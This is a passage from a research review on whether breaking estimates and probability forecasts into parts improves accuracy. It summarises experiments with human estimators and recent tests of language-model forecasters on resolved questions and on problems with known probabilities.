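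The correct answer to the film question was 51 million packs. Across three groups of students, the median direct estimate was off by a factor of 5 to 21, and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 2 to 7. On American tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. Over all 13 comparisons, decomposed estimates were worse in one and significantly better in nine. Decomposition barely helped on the number of American families, where the direct estimates were already within a factor of 1.4. Direct estimates were much less accurate for the number of postcards Philadelphia schools had sent in for a radio contest. Decomposition cut the median error on that question from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, a large improvement that still left the estimates too inaccurate to be useful.

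Only about 25 people answered each version. The median error of the direct tobacco guesses was 9 in one group and 103 in another, so the size of any single gain is unreliable. The results across problems better support the finding that breaking an estimate into parts helped students more when they knew less about the quantity.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study with 16 problems in 1988. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, sorted those problems by the size of the right answer and by how much the direct guessers disagreed. On the six problems with large answers and wide disagreement, the direct group's average guess was typically off by a factor of 99 and the decomposed group's by a factor of 3. On the five with smaller answers and little disagreement, the factors were 1.8 and 2.3, so decomposition made the estimates slightly worse. The contrast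 is somewhat biased in favour of the hypothesis, because MacGregor and Armstrong left out the five problems in between and chose their cut-offs after seeing the data.

They then ran a new experiment with ten problems and 280 people, who were recruited through a university newspaper and randomly assigned to one of the two methods. The errors in the table are geometric means (averages taken on a log scale) of the individual error ratios. A figure above 1 in the last column means decomposition was more accurate.

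| Quantity | Right answer | Direct error | Decomposed error | Direct ÷ decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 20 |
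| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

For the six large quantities, the median error ratio fell from about 27 to about 8.5, a threefold improvement. The paper describes this as roughly a 20-fold improvement because it treats 19.78, the median difference between the two error ratios, as a factor. Only three of the five gains were statistically clear. For the four small quantities, the median increase in error is about 50% when calculated by dividing the ratios. The paper's figure of 458% is wrong for the same reason as its 20-fold figure. Only the result for Argentine immigrants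 was a statistically clear loss.

The question about car accidents shows where the large gains came from. The right answer was 24.1 million, but three quarters of the direct guesses were below 1.5 million. People with no feeling for a number that size seem to have named one that sounded reasonable. The middle half of the decomposed guesses ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, so they were more scattered than the direct guesses but fell on both sides of the truth. Splitting helped here more by removing a shared bias than by cancelling random errors, which is the usual argument for decomposition.

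Decomposition made estimates worse in the Argentine problem, where the right answer was 2,800. Direct guesses mostly fell between 2,000 and 20,000. The decomposed version started from the US population, and the middle half of its answers ran from 4,000 to 550,000. The median guess at the population was wrong by only a factor of two, so most of the error came from the other factors. To get from about 250 million people to 2,800 immigrants, those factors have to multiply to about 1 in 90,000. That fraction is more extreme than the number people were originally asked to estimate, and they probably find it as hard to judge as a number in the billions.

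Splitting estimates into parts also did little to improve precision. Across the ten problems, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of decomposed estimates came within 10% of the right answer. Splitting mainly helped by reducing the number of people who made very large errors.

### Rules for when to split

Donald MacGregor reviewed this evidence in 2001. Green, Graefe and Armstrong report in *Forecasting Principles* (2010) that he drew on three studies with 15 tests and found that decomposition reduced error by 42% under high uncertainty. The studies described above also contain 15 high-uncertainty problems (three, six and six), so the review probably summarizes the same data rather than adding evidence. Armstrong was an author of two of the three studies and edited the handbook in which the review appeared.

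The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends splitting an estimate into parts only when people can estimate the parts more accurately, or more confidently, than the whole. It also recommends collecting several estimates and trying more than one way of splitting the same problem before settling on a final number.

A forecaster still has to tell in advance whether a problem qualifies for decomposition. Asking people how much they know seems to work about as well as asking more elaborate questions. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people to rate their knowledge and their expected accuracy, and to state their chance of being within 10% of the truth. Across six problems, the correlations among the three measures were all above 0.99.

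Their other test is less reliable. They suggest comparing how much people disagree under each method, and using direct estimates if people disagree less on those. For the car accidents, following that rule would have meant using the direct estimates, whose typical error was 50 times larger than that of the decomposed estimates. The direct guessers agreed with one another because nearly all of them guessed too low.

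### When the answer is a probability

Fewer studies have split probabilities, and their results are weaker. The post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review, which found that few researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that judged the whole at once. The successes listed in the review mostly involve time series, such as estimating a trend and a seasonal pattern separately. The post points out that this is very different from multiplying probabilities for a yes-or-no event. It proposes a small trial in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, some split and some not, in under six hours.

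*The Consistency, Coherence and Calibration of Holistic, Decomposed and Recomposed Judgemental Probability Forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) is probably the closest thing to such a trial. The researchers asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound ones in which several things had to happen. They also collected the probabilities of the separate events and the conditional probabilities, and combined these by formula. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones. The researchers had also expected people whose probabilities were more coherent to forecast more accurately, but they found no close relationship between the two.

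*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, by contrast, reports that decomposition improved estimates. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by giving conditional probabilities, which a formula then combined. The combined answers scored better on a quadratic rule like the Brier score and changed less when the students took the same questionnaire again. The paper attributes the gain to the formula, which averages out random error and moderates answers that are too extreme.

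These two results may not conflict, because Wright and colleagues studied compound events, and errors build up more in a product than in a weighted average. But one study also used forecasts, while the other used facts that the students might half remember. There are too few experiments to tell which difference matters.

In two studies from 1993, participants estimated a whole probability distribution, which states how likely an unknown quantity is to fall in each range. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, found that splitting the estimate into parts did not improve accuracy or calibration overall, even though participants reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, as MacGregor and Armstrong note. This casts doubt on the advice to split whenever people are more confident about the parts. Hora, Dodd and Hora did find decomposition more accurate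 for three quantities of at least eight digits, among them the sales of a chain of drugstores in Hawaii. That fits the earlier pattern of gains on very large numbers, but we can infer little from it about probabilities of ordinary size.

People may not retain a correct method after using it. In *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984) gave college students probability problems that have a known correct answer but that people tend to get wrong because they ignore how common something is to begin with. Students who only listed the relevant factors did no better than a control group. Students given a step-by-step procedure did much better than the control group on the first problem but no better on the second. A tutorial explaining the reasoning worked best, but even with it, only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second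 were within ten percentage points of the correct one. Many of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

### How the list of parts changes the answer

Someone has to choose the parts into which an estimate is split, and that choice affects how people judge them. All these studies, however, treat the split as a neutral tool.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. It covered reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and its last branch was "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full tree assigned about 8% to "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three branches removed and should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems" to account for the missing causes,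 but they assigned only 14%. *Fault Trees* describes them as "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Adding detail to the branches made little difference, but people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two.

A catch-all category only partly protects a forecaster against forgotten routes to an outcome. If a user lists the ways a bill could become law and adds "some other way", the probability for that last item will probably be too low.

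Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account in 1994, which they called *support theory*. In their view people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

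P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

*Unpacking* a description means naming its parts. This reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probability of different causes of death for a person chosen at random from everyone who had died in the United States in the previous year. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, or 1.26 times the figure for the single category. The increase was larger for unnatural causes. The single category received 32%, while accidents alone received 32%, homicide 10% and other unnatural causes 11%, for a total of 53%.

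The true shares were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural. Unpacking moved the natural estimate closer to the truth, from 58% to 73%, but moved the unnatural estimate much further away, from 32% to 53%. Both estimates rose because of how people respond to lists, and more detail does not by itself make a list more accurate. *Standards and Practices for Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2001) cites a related finding by Karl Teigen that forecasters' probabilities often add up to more than 100% as new outcomes are added to the list.

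In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking an event can lower its judged probability, rather than raise it, when the named examples are unusual. People may judge a list of rare diseases followed by "or any other disease" less likely than "disease" alone, presumably because the list draws attention to unlikely examples. The estimate seems to depend on which parts are named as well as how many.

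In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described another effect, *partition dependence*. They suggest that people dividing probability among n categories start by giving each category 1/n, then adjust too little for what they know. In their experiments, the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The bias remained when the researchers controlled for forgotten possibilities, so forgetting can't fully explain it.

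A simple version of their idea, with made-up numbers, shows how much the choice of categories can matter. Suppose a forecaster believes a bill has a 30% chance of passing, but gives a quarter of the weight to an equal split across the listed categories. With the two categories "passes" and "fails", the answer is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30% = 35%. If the form instead lists five ways of failing, the equal share for passing drops to one sixth, and the answer falls to about 27%.

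The same bias affects chains of steps, because each step either happens or doesn't, and its estimate is pulled towards 50%. Suppose an event needs four steps, each with a 95% chance given the ones before. Its true probability is 81%, and a forecaster with this bias would directly estimate 74%. If asked about each step, the forecaster would answer 84%, and the product would be only 49%. The product can therefore be too low even if the chain omits no route to the event and the forecaster understands the conditions. If each step has a 20% chance instead, the step-by-step estimate is closer than the direct one. The true probability is 0.16%, the direct estimate is 12.6%, and the product is 0.6%. If people do behave like this, splitting an estimate into steps reduces accuracy most for likely events and improves it most for rare ones.

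### What may carry over to language models

The large gains in these experiments occurred where direct guesses were wrong by factors of 20 or more. An ordinary forecast doesn't allow errors that large. If a model gives an event a 30% chance, the true probability can be at most about three times higher. Only very small probabilities resemble the large quantities in the human studies. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, which they put at one in 100 million, but none of their ten problems had a tiny answer. Their Argentine problem is also a warning for anyone who estimates a rare risk, since one of the parts may be a fraction as hard to judge as the risk itself.

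A problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model. People misjudged the area of the United States by a factor of 34, but the figure almost certainly appears many times in a capable language model's training data, so splitting the question could only add error. The human results therefore support splitting questions where a model's direct answers are poor, and researchers have to measure where that is the case. The small models that did badly on Fermi questions look like better candidates for splitting than the strongest models answering questions about familiar facts.

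Few of Armstrong's students wrote down any calculations when they answered directly, so the experiment compared quick guesses with worked estimates. A formal split would help less if a model has already split the question in its reasoning. Participants also mostly used splits that researchers had carefully designed, while a model often has to write its own. When Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who made their own splits with 11 who received one, those who made their own did worse on both questions, though the difference was not significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people could learn to construct complete and useful splits for checking an estimate, but that a wrong fact in one could seriously bias the result. The same problem would arise if a model confidently misremembered a figure.

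Some human difficulties should matter less. A model doesn't get tired after the tenth sub-question, and it can leave the multiplication to a calculator.

It is harder to predict whether unpacking and partition dependence affect models. Models learn from text written by people, so they may show the same effects. But Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start from an equal split and adjust too little, and a model may not produce its numbers that way. A user can test this by asking a model for the probability that the bill passes, once with a single category for failure and once with five, in separate conversations. If the two answers differ by more than answers to the same question vary across repeated runs, the choice of categories has affected the forecast.

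## Language models on forecasting questions that have resolved

Experiments with people can only suggest how language models behave. Models have now forecast thousands of questions whose outcomes are known, so their accuracy can be measured directly. Most of the published scores, though, measure a whole forecasting system. Only a few come from trials in which researchers changed how a model reached its estimate and kept everything else the same.

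### Where models stand against people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Some ask whether a published figure, such as a share price or a temperature, will be higher on a later date. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The top system belongs to the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed gap in their scores would arise by chance about 41% of the time. On the market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before.

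*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a firm that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects that the comparison relies on human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the two years since then, and concedes that this becomes less reliable over time.

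The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving current professionals and bots (automated forecasters) the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, one point means assigning roughly 1% more probability, in relative terms, to the actual outcome, so the lead is very small, and it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. But Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin" describes the tournaments up to mid-2025. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete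 with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

Good Judgment's stronger complaint is that ForecastBench systems can see the current market price on market questions. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters score worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beats it. A system can therefore rank high on these questions by staying close to the price, without a good method of its own for estimating probabilities.

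Even a leaderboard without that flaw couldn't show whether direct or decomposed estimates are better. It ranks whole systems, which differ in their models, searches, number of forecasts averaged and final adjustments, and each system submits only one probability per question. Cassi's system, for example, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters news, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. Sub-questions are therefore compatible with excellent forecasting, perhaps because they lead to better searches. But the system doesn't use a formula to calculate its answer from the parts, and the leaderboard has no entry for the same system without sub-questions.

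High scores on ordinary questions also don't show that models can judge conditional probabilities, which most decomposed estimates need. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

### Prompts that ask for parts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, varied only the wording of the prompt. They gave 100 ForecastBench questions to four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B), and each model answered them under 38 prompts. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 each added or changed one idea, and several told the model to split the question. The researchers preregistered their analysis. In the table, a negative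 change means a better Brier score than the control prompt's.

| What the prompt asks for | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only a probability (control) | – | 13.4 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 points |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 points |
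| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

Only the last of these changes is statistically significant. Each has a margin of error of about ±0.011, so the effect of the Fermi prompt could be anywhere from a slight improvement to a loss of almost 0.02. Step-by-step reasoning would have passed the usual 5% threshold if it had been the only prompt tested, but among 37 prompts, one or two would be expected to pass it by chance.

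With the time prompt, the model had to estimate a probability for each period before the deadline and consider how the probabilities compound. If a company has a 5% chance of going bankrupt in each of the next four weeks, given that it has survived until then, the chance that it goes bankrupt within the four weeks is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. In theory, this split has an advantage over a chain of causal steps because the periods cover all the time available, so they can't leave out a route to the event. Time decomposition did slightly better than the control and event decomposition slightly worse, but the difference of 0.015 between the two decompositions is at most suggestive of this advantage.

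The Bayesian prompt told the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each more specific piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The prompt also moved forecasts further from 50%, which tends to worsen the scores of a forecaster with little skill. These models had little skill, with average Brier scores from 0.208 to 0.227, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the move away from 50% can't fully explain the prompt's effect on scores, because step-by-step reasoning and the Fermi prompt moved forecasts equally far from 50% and their scores changed in opposite directions.

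In a second study on the same questions, the researchers added o1 and o1-mini, two early models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. They tested 18 longer prompts, and only one had a significant effect. Although superforecasters wrote that prompt, it made forecasts worse by 0.023. It tells the model to state the odds of the event, think of two or three other statements that would make the event more or less likely, give new odds assuming each is true, and then settle on final odds.

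This procedure is half of a scenario split. A model forecasting whether a bill will pass might give it a 70% chance if the head of government endorses it and a 10% chance if the governing coalition collapses. To combine these estimates, the model would also need the probability of an endorsement and the bill's chance without one, but the prompt doesn't request either. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, compared with 42–45% for each model over all prompts. Perhaps the models gave vivid conditions too much weight because the prompt didn't require them to estimate how likely those conditions were.

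These trials are a weak guide to what a current system should do. The prompts contained instructions and a question but no news, and the models are about two years old. Some of the questions were also poorly suited to splitting, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on 15 December than on 8 December. Each model wrote its parts and its final answer in a single reply, so no formula calculated the answer from the parts. The result for Bayesian prompts has a little more support. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, notes that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse in two further rounds of prompt testing, though the samples were small.

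### Sub-forecasts as extra information

Bosse and colleagues used much stronger models and gave them news. They drew 500 questions at random from a set of 1,499 about late 2025, such as whether a British sentencing bill would receive Royal Assent by the end of the year. GPT-5 forecast three to five subquestions for each without being shown the headline question, and Gemini 3 Pro then forecast that question. Gemini's Brier score was 0.132 when it was given the sub-forecasts and their research, and 0.141 when it was not.

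When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-forecasts did better in 94.4% of the samples. The paper calls the improvement significant, but this is just short of the conventional 95%, even on a one-sided test. The gain is plausible, but 500 questions are too few to establish it firmly. Schoenegger and colleagues could easily have missed an effect this small.

A breakdown of the scores gives a clearer idea of what changed. Bosse and colleagues group the forecasts into ten bins and use the identity

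Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and how often those events happened. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates more likely events from less likely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of questions that resolved yes, so it is the same for both versions.

| | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
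|---|---|---|---|
| Without sub-forecasts | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| With sub-forecasts | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.132 |

The gain came entirely from better calibration, while refinement became slightly worse. A user can correct poor calibration more easily by adjusting for the forecaster's past record. If such a correction removed all the calibration error, the version without sub-forecasts would score 0.141 − 0.026 = 0.115 and the version with them 0.132 − 0.008 = 0.124, so the version without them would rank higher. No real correction is perfect, and the small difference in refinement may be noise. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that *Platt scaling*, a standard correction that fits a curve from past forecasts to outcomes, improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, which is more than the gain from sub-forecasts.

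Gemini's calibration error without sub-forecasts may also have been high on the 500 questions by chance. On the full set of questions it was 0.013, half as large. If the full set is more representative, the sub-forecasts had less error to correct than the experiment suggests.

It is unclear what caused the gain, because the subquestions brought a second round of research that gave Gemini more to read. Information matters a great deal in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search from another system, the AIA Forecaster, made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. The second round also took place two days after the first, with some retries later still. Two days is a short time for questions that stayed open until the end of December, but events in that time could decide a question that was about to resolve.

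The sub-forecasts also gave Gemini another model's estimates, and extra estimates can improve a forecast even when the question isn't decomposed. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a repair step that received ten independent runs of the same question, and no related questions, lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the final model an equal amount of same-day research and additional forecasts on the headline question, then test whether subquestions still improved the forecast.

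Even a clean result would not have supported decomposed estimates, because Gemini estimated the probability directly in both conditions. Nor could a formula have replaced Gemini's judgement. The agent that wrote the subquestions was told to make them diverse and their answers uncertain, and such questions needn't cover every way the event could happen or form a chain.

### What bot makers report

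After each tournament, Metaculus asks bot builders how their bots work. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares the spring 2026 answers with the bots' scores. Bots that generated and researched subquestions tended to score higher, with a correlation of +0.24 across 41 bots. The p-value is 0.129, or 0.475 after correction for the 33 features in the analysis. A correlation of this size would account for about 6% of the variation in scores, and with only 41 bots, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.5.

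Scenario analysis, in which the bot explicitly considers possible futures, had a correlation of −0.10, also indistinguishable from zero. None of the 33 features was statistically significant after correction. The closest was using GPT-5.4 for the final prediction, with a correlation of +0.42.

These correlations would be weak evidence even if they were larger. A developer who adds subquestions has probably also spent more time on the bot and paid for more searches, and development time correlated more strongly with scores than subquestions did. The patterns also change from season to season. In the autumn 2025 survey, prizewinners who calculated base rates rigorously did better than other winners (+0.38), as did those who capped extreme predictions (+0.48). In spring 2026, the figures were close to zero (+0.02 and −0.03), though they covered all the bots rather than only the winners.

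### A calculated and a judged probability from the same evidence

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It describes a forecasting agent, BLF, that takes up to ten steps, most of them web searches. After each step, the agent rewrites a short record containing a probability, the main evidence on both sides and the open questions. The final probability is the model's own judgement. Murphy then replayed the same search results for 80 questions and calculated a probability from separately rated parts.

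The calculation uses Bayes's rule in log-odds. It starts with the market price where there is one, or otherwise 50%, and adds a term for each search:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₜ).

A model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes and, in a separate call, how typical they would be if it were no. Each λ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the yes rating to the no rating, after adding 0.5 to both so that a rating of zero can't produce an infinite result. The factor α scales the evidence down. Suppose the starting probability is 30% and the ratings are 8 for yes and 4 for no. Then λ = ln(8.5/4.5) = 0.64, which raises the probability to 45% at full weight and to 35% with α = 0.35.

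| | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own judgement | 70.4 | 0.088 |
| Best calculated version | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Starting probability, ignoring the searches | 63.1 | 0.136 |

The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The calculation achieved only about two fifths of the improvement that the agent's judgement achieved with the same search evidence. Murphy tried eight versions of the calculation, varying how much earlier evidence the rater saw and whether it read the raw search results or a summary. All eight scored below the agent.

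The low value of α fits the theory of correlated errors. If ten articles report one announcement, a formula that adds them up at full weight counts the announcement ten times. In principle, a rater that sees all the earlier results can allow for the overlap. But when Murphy gave the rater the raw history without the agent's summary of the evidence, the best α was zero, so the searches contributed nothing to the calculation. With summarised results, conditioning on the history worked better.

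Murphy's set-up favoured the calculation by tuning α on the same 80 questions used for scoring. But it also put the calculation at a disadvantage by using ratings of how typical some text looks, which are a crude substitute for probabilities. (Asking a model for the ratio directly worked even worse, and often gave the wrong sign.) The ratings also came from Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro used for BLF's main results, so the difference between models may explain part of the gap. Murphy reports no margin of error for the difference between judgement and calculation.

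Still, this is the best evidence here on whether to use a formula in place of a capable model's own reading of the news, and it favours the model's reading. Murphy tested only splitting a question by pieces of evidence, not by chains of steps or scenarios. A chain of legislative steps has fewer parts, and they are easier to define than the typicality of a page of search results.

BLF's written record is a milder kind of structure. Murphy tested it on many more questions, about 400, by running the same agent with and without it. The record raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, both clearly more than chance would explain. For GPT-5.4, the index was 0.4 points lower with the record, which is compatible with no effect.

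Nearly all of the improvement came on market questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 5.3 points, equivalent to a fall in the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. Murphy doesn't know why the record helped one company's models and not the other's, but notes that it made the Gemini models steadier. Across five attempts at the same market question, the standard deviation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. The prompt for these questions included the market price, so the record may have helped partly by keeping the model's forecasts near a price that was already a good estimate. The model uses the record to organise evidence but still chooses the probability itself, so the gain supports careful notes more than calculated estimates.

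### Longer reasoning

Extra reasoning made little difference to the forecasts of 2024 models, even though a model that reasons for longer has more chance to split the question on its own. The step-by-step prompt improved the Brier score by 0.011, as described above. In the second study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the reasoning model o1 scored 0.216, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 0.208. That study wasn't designed to compare models, and o1 had no news to reason about, so it had little to gain from thinking longer.

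More recent results look better for reasoning. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran its own bots with the same prompt and news search, and entered two models at both a high and a lower reasoning setting. A score of zero means a bot did about as well as the other Metaculus bots.

| Model | High setting (95% interval) | Lower setting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1) | 6.5 (3.7 to 9.3) |
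| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.9 (6.4 to 11.5) | 6.2 (2.9 to 9.5) |

Both models scored between two and three points higher with more reasoning. The intervals overlap, but all four bots answered the same 297 questions. Comparing their scores question by question would remove the variation due to question difficulty and could show a clearer difference.

Even at the lower setting, the shared prompt makes every bot write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario for no and one for yes before it gives a probability. The two or three points therefore measure the value of adding more reasoning to a short structured answer. The control prompt of Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to an immediate answer, but only for models that are now two years old.

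## Language models on problems with a known right probability

A resolved question shows whether an event happened but not how likely it was, so researchers need hundreds of questions to compare two ways of forecasting. They can avoid this problem by writing questions whose right probability follows from the information supplied. They can then measure the error in each answer and, when a direct and a decomposed estimate disagree, see which is closer to the right probability.

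Potash scored both estimates in this way for seven current models. Neither estimate was reliably better, but answers tended to be much less accurate when the two were far apart.

### How the test works

Each problem has a hidden fact that the model must infer. In some problems, sources with track records report on a claim, and the hidden fact is whether a source is careful or careless. In others, an inspection log gives clues about which of three faults a machine has. A third kind concerns claims with several linked parts and separate reports on each part. All three kinds have a numerical version that states every probability and a verbal version that uses phrases such as "almost always correct". A few other problems, always numerical, use tables of battery tests and concern the effect of a charging method. Potash had Scientist AI in mind, a proposed predictor whose training penalises inconsistent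 probabilities, but the seven models had no such training.

One numerical problem is about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. The Vigoum Gazette reports that the plant will stay open, but only one of its three checked past reports was correct. A source with no track record agrees with the Gazette, and a source that was correct in all five of its past reports disagrees.

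The hidden fact is whether the Gazette is careful. A careful source would produce the Gazette's record, one right report and two wrong ones in a given order, with probability 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.019. For a careless source the figure is 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.111. Weighting these by 65% and 35% gives a 24% chance that the Gazette is careful. Its new report agrees with the likelier outcome, which raises the chance to 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the probability that it closes is

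0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model answers the whole question and each part in separate conversations. If it gets every part right but says 25% when asked directly, its residual is −0.28 in log-odds. Or it might get the direct answer right but overlook the Gazette's record and use the general figure of 65% for the probability that the Gazette is careful. The decomposed estimate would then be 0.65 × 0.114 + 0.35 × 0.374 = 20.5%, which is a third too low even though both conditional probabilities are correct.

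All seven models answered 90 problems of this type and five battery tables. Each linked claim can be split in two ways, so the 90 problems give 130 comparisons between a direct and a decomposed estimate, 80 of them from linked claims.

### Noise and persistent incoherence

Two estimates can differ just because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question. To measure this, Potash worded 57 of the problems in three ways, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a problem's residuals across the three wordings are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they average zero, and the differences come only from the wording. If they are +0.4, +0.3 and +0.5, the model's judgements conflict however the user phrases the question.

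The calculation treats each residual as a fixed part plus noise. The variance across the three wordings estimates the noise variance, σ². An average of three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so the persistent part is

√(average of the squared three-wording means − σ²/3).

| Model | Mean residual | Noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
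| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The mean residuals, which ignore sign, correspond to average gaps of between 1.5 and 6.1 percentage points. (The last two columns are root mean squares over the reworded problems, which give large gaps more weight, so the persistent part can exceed the mean residual.)

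Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but they need different remedies. Averaging nine wordings would cut GLM's noise from 0.53 to about 0.18 and leave little disagreement. It would cut Gemini's noise just as much but leave a persistent disagreement of about 0.28. A fixed correction wouldn't help much, because most of the persistent disagreement varies in size and direction from problem to problem. On average, Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 above its decomposed ones, and Gemini's were 0.11 below.

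The intervals are wide, and three near-synonyms are a modest test of persistence. All the conditional questions also used the same wording, which told the model to suppose it had learned the hidden fact from a completely reliable check. Different wording might change some of the "persistent" gaps.

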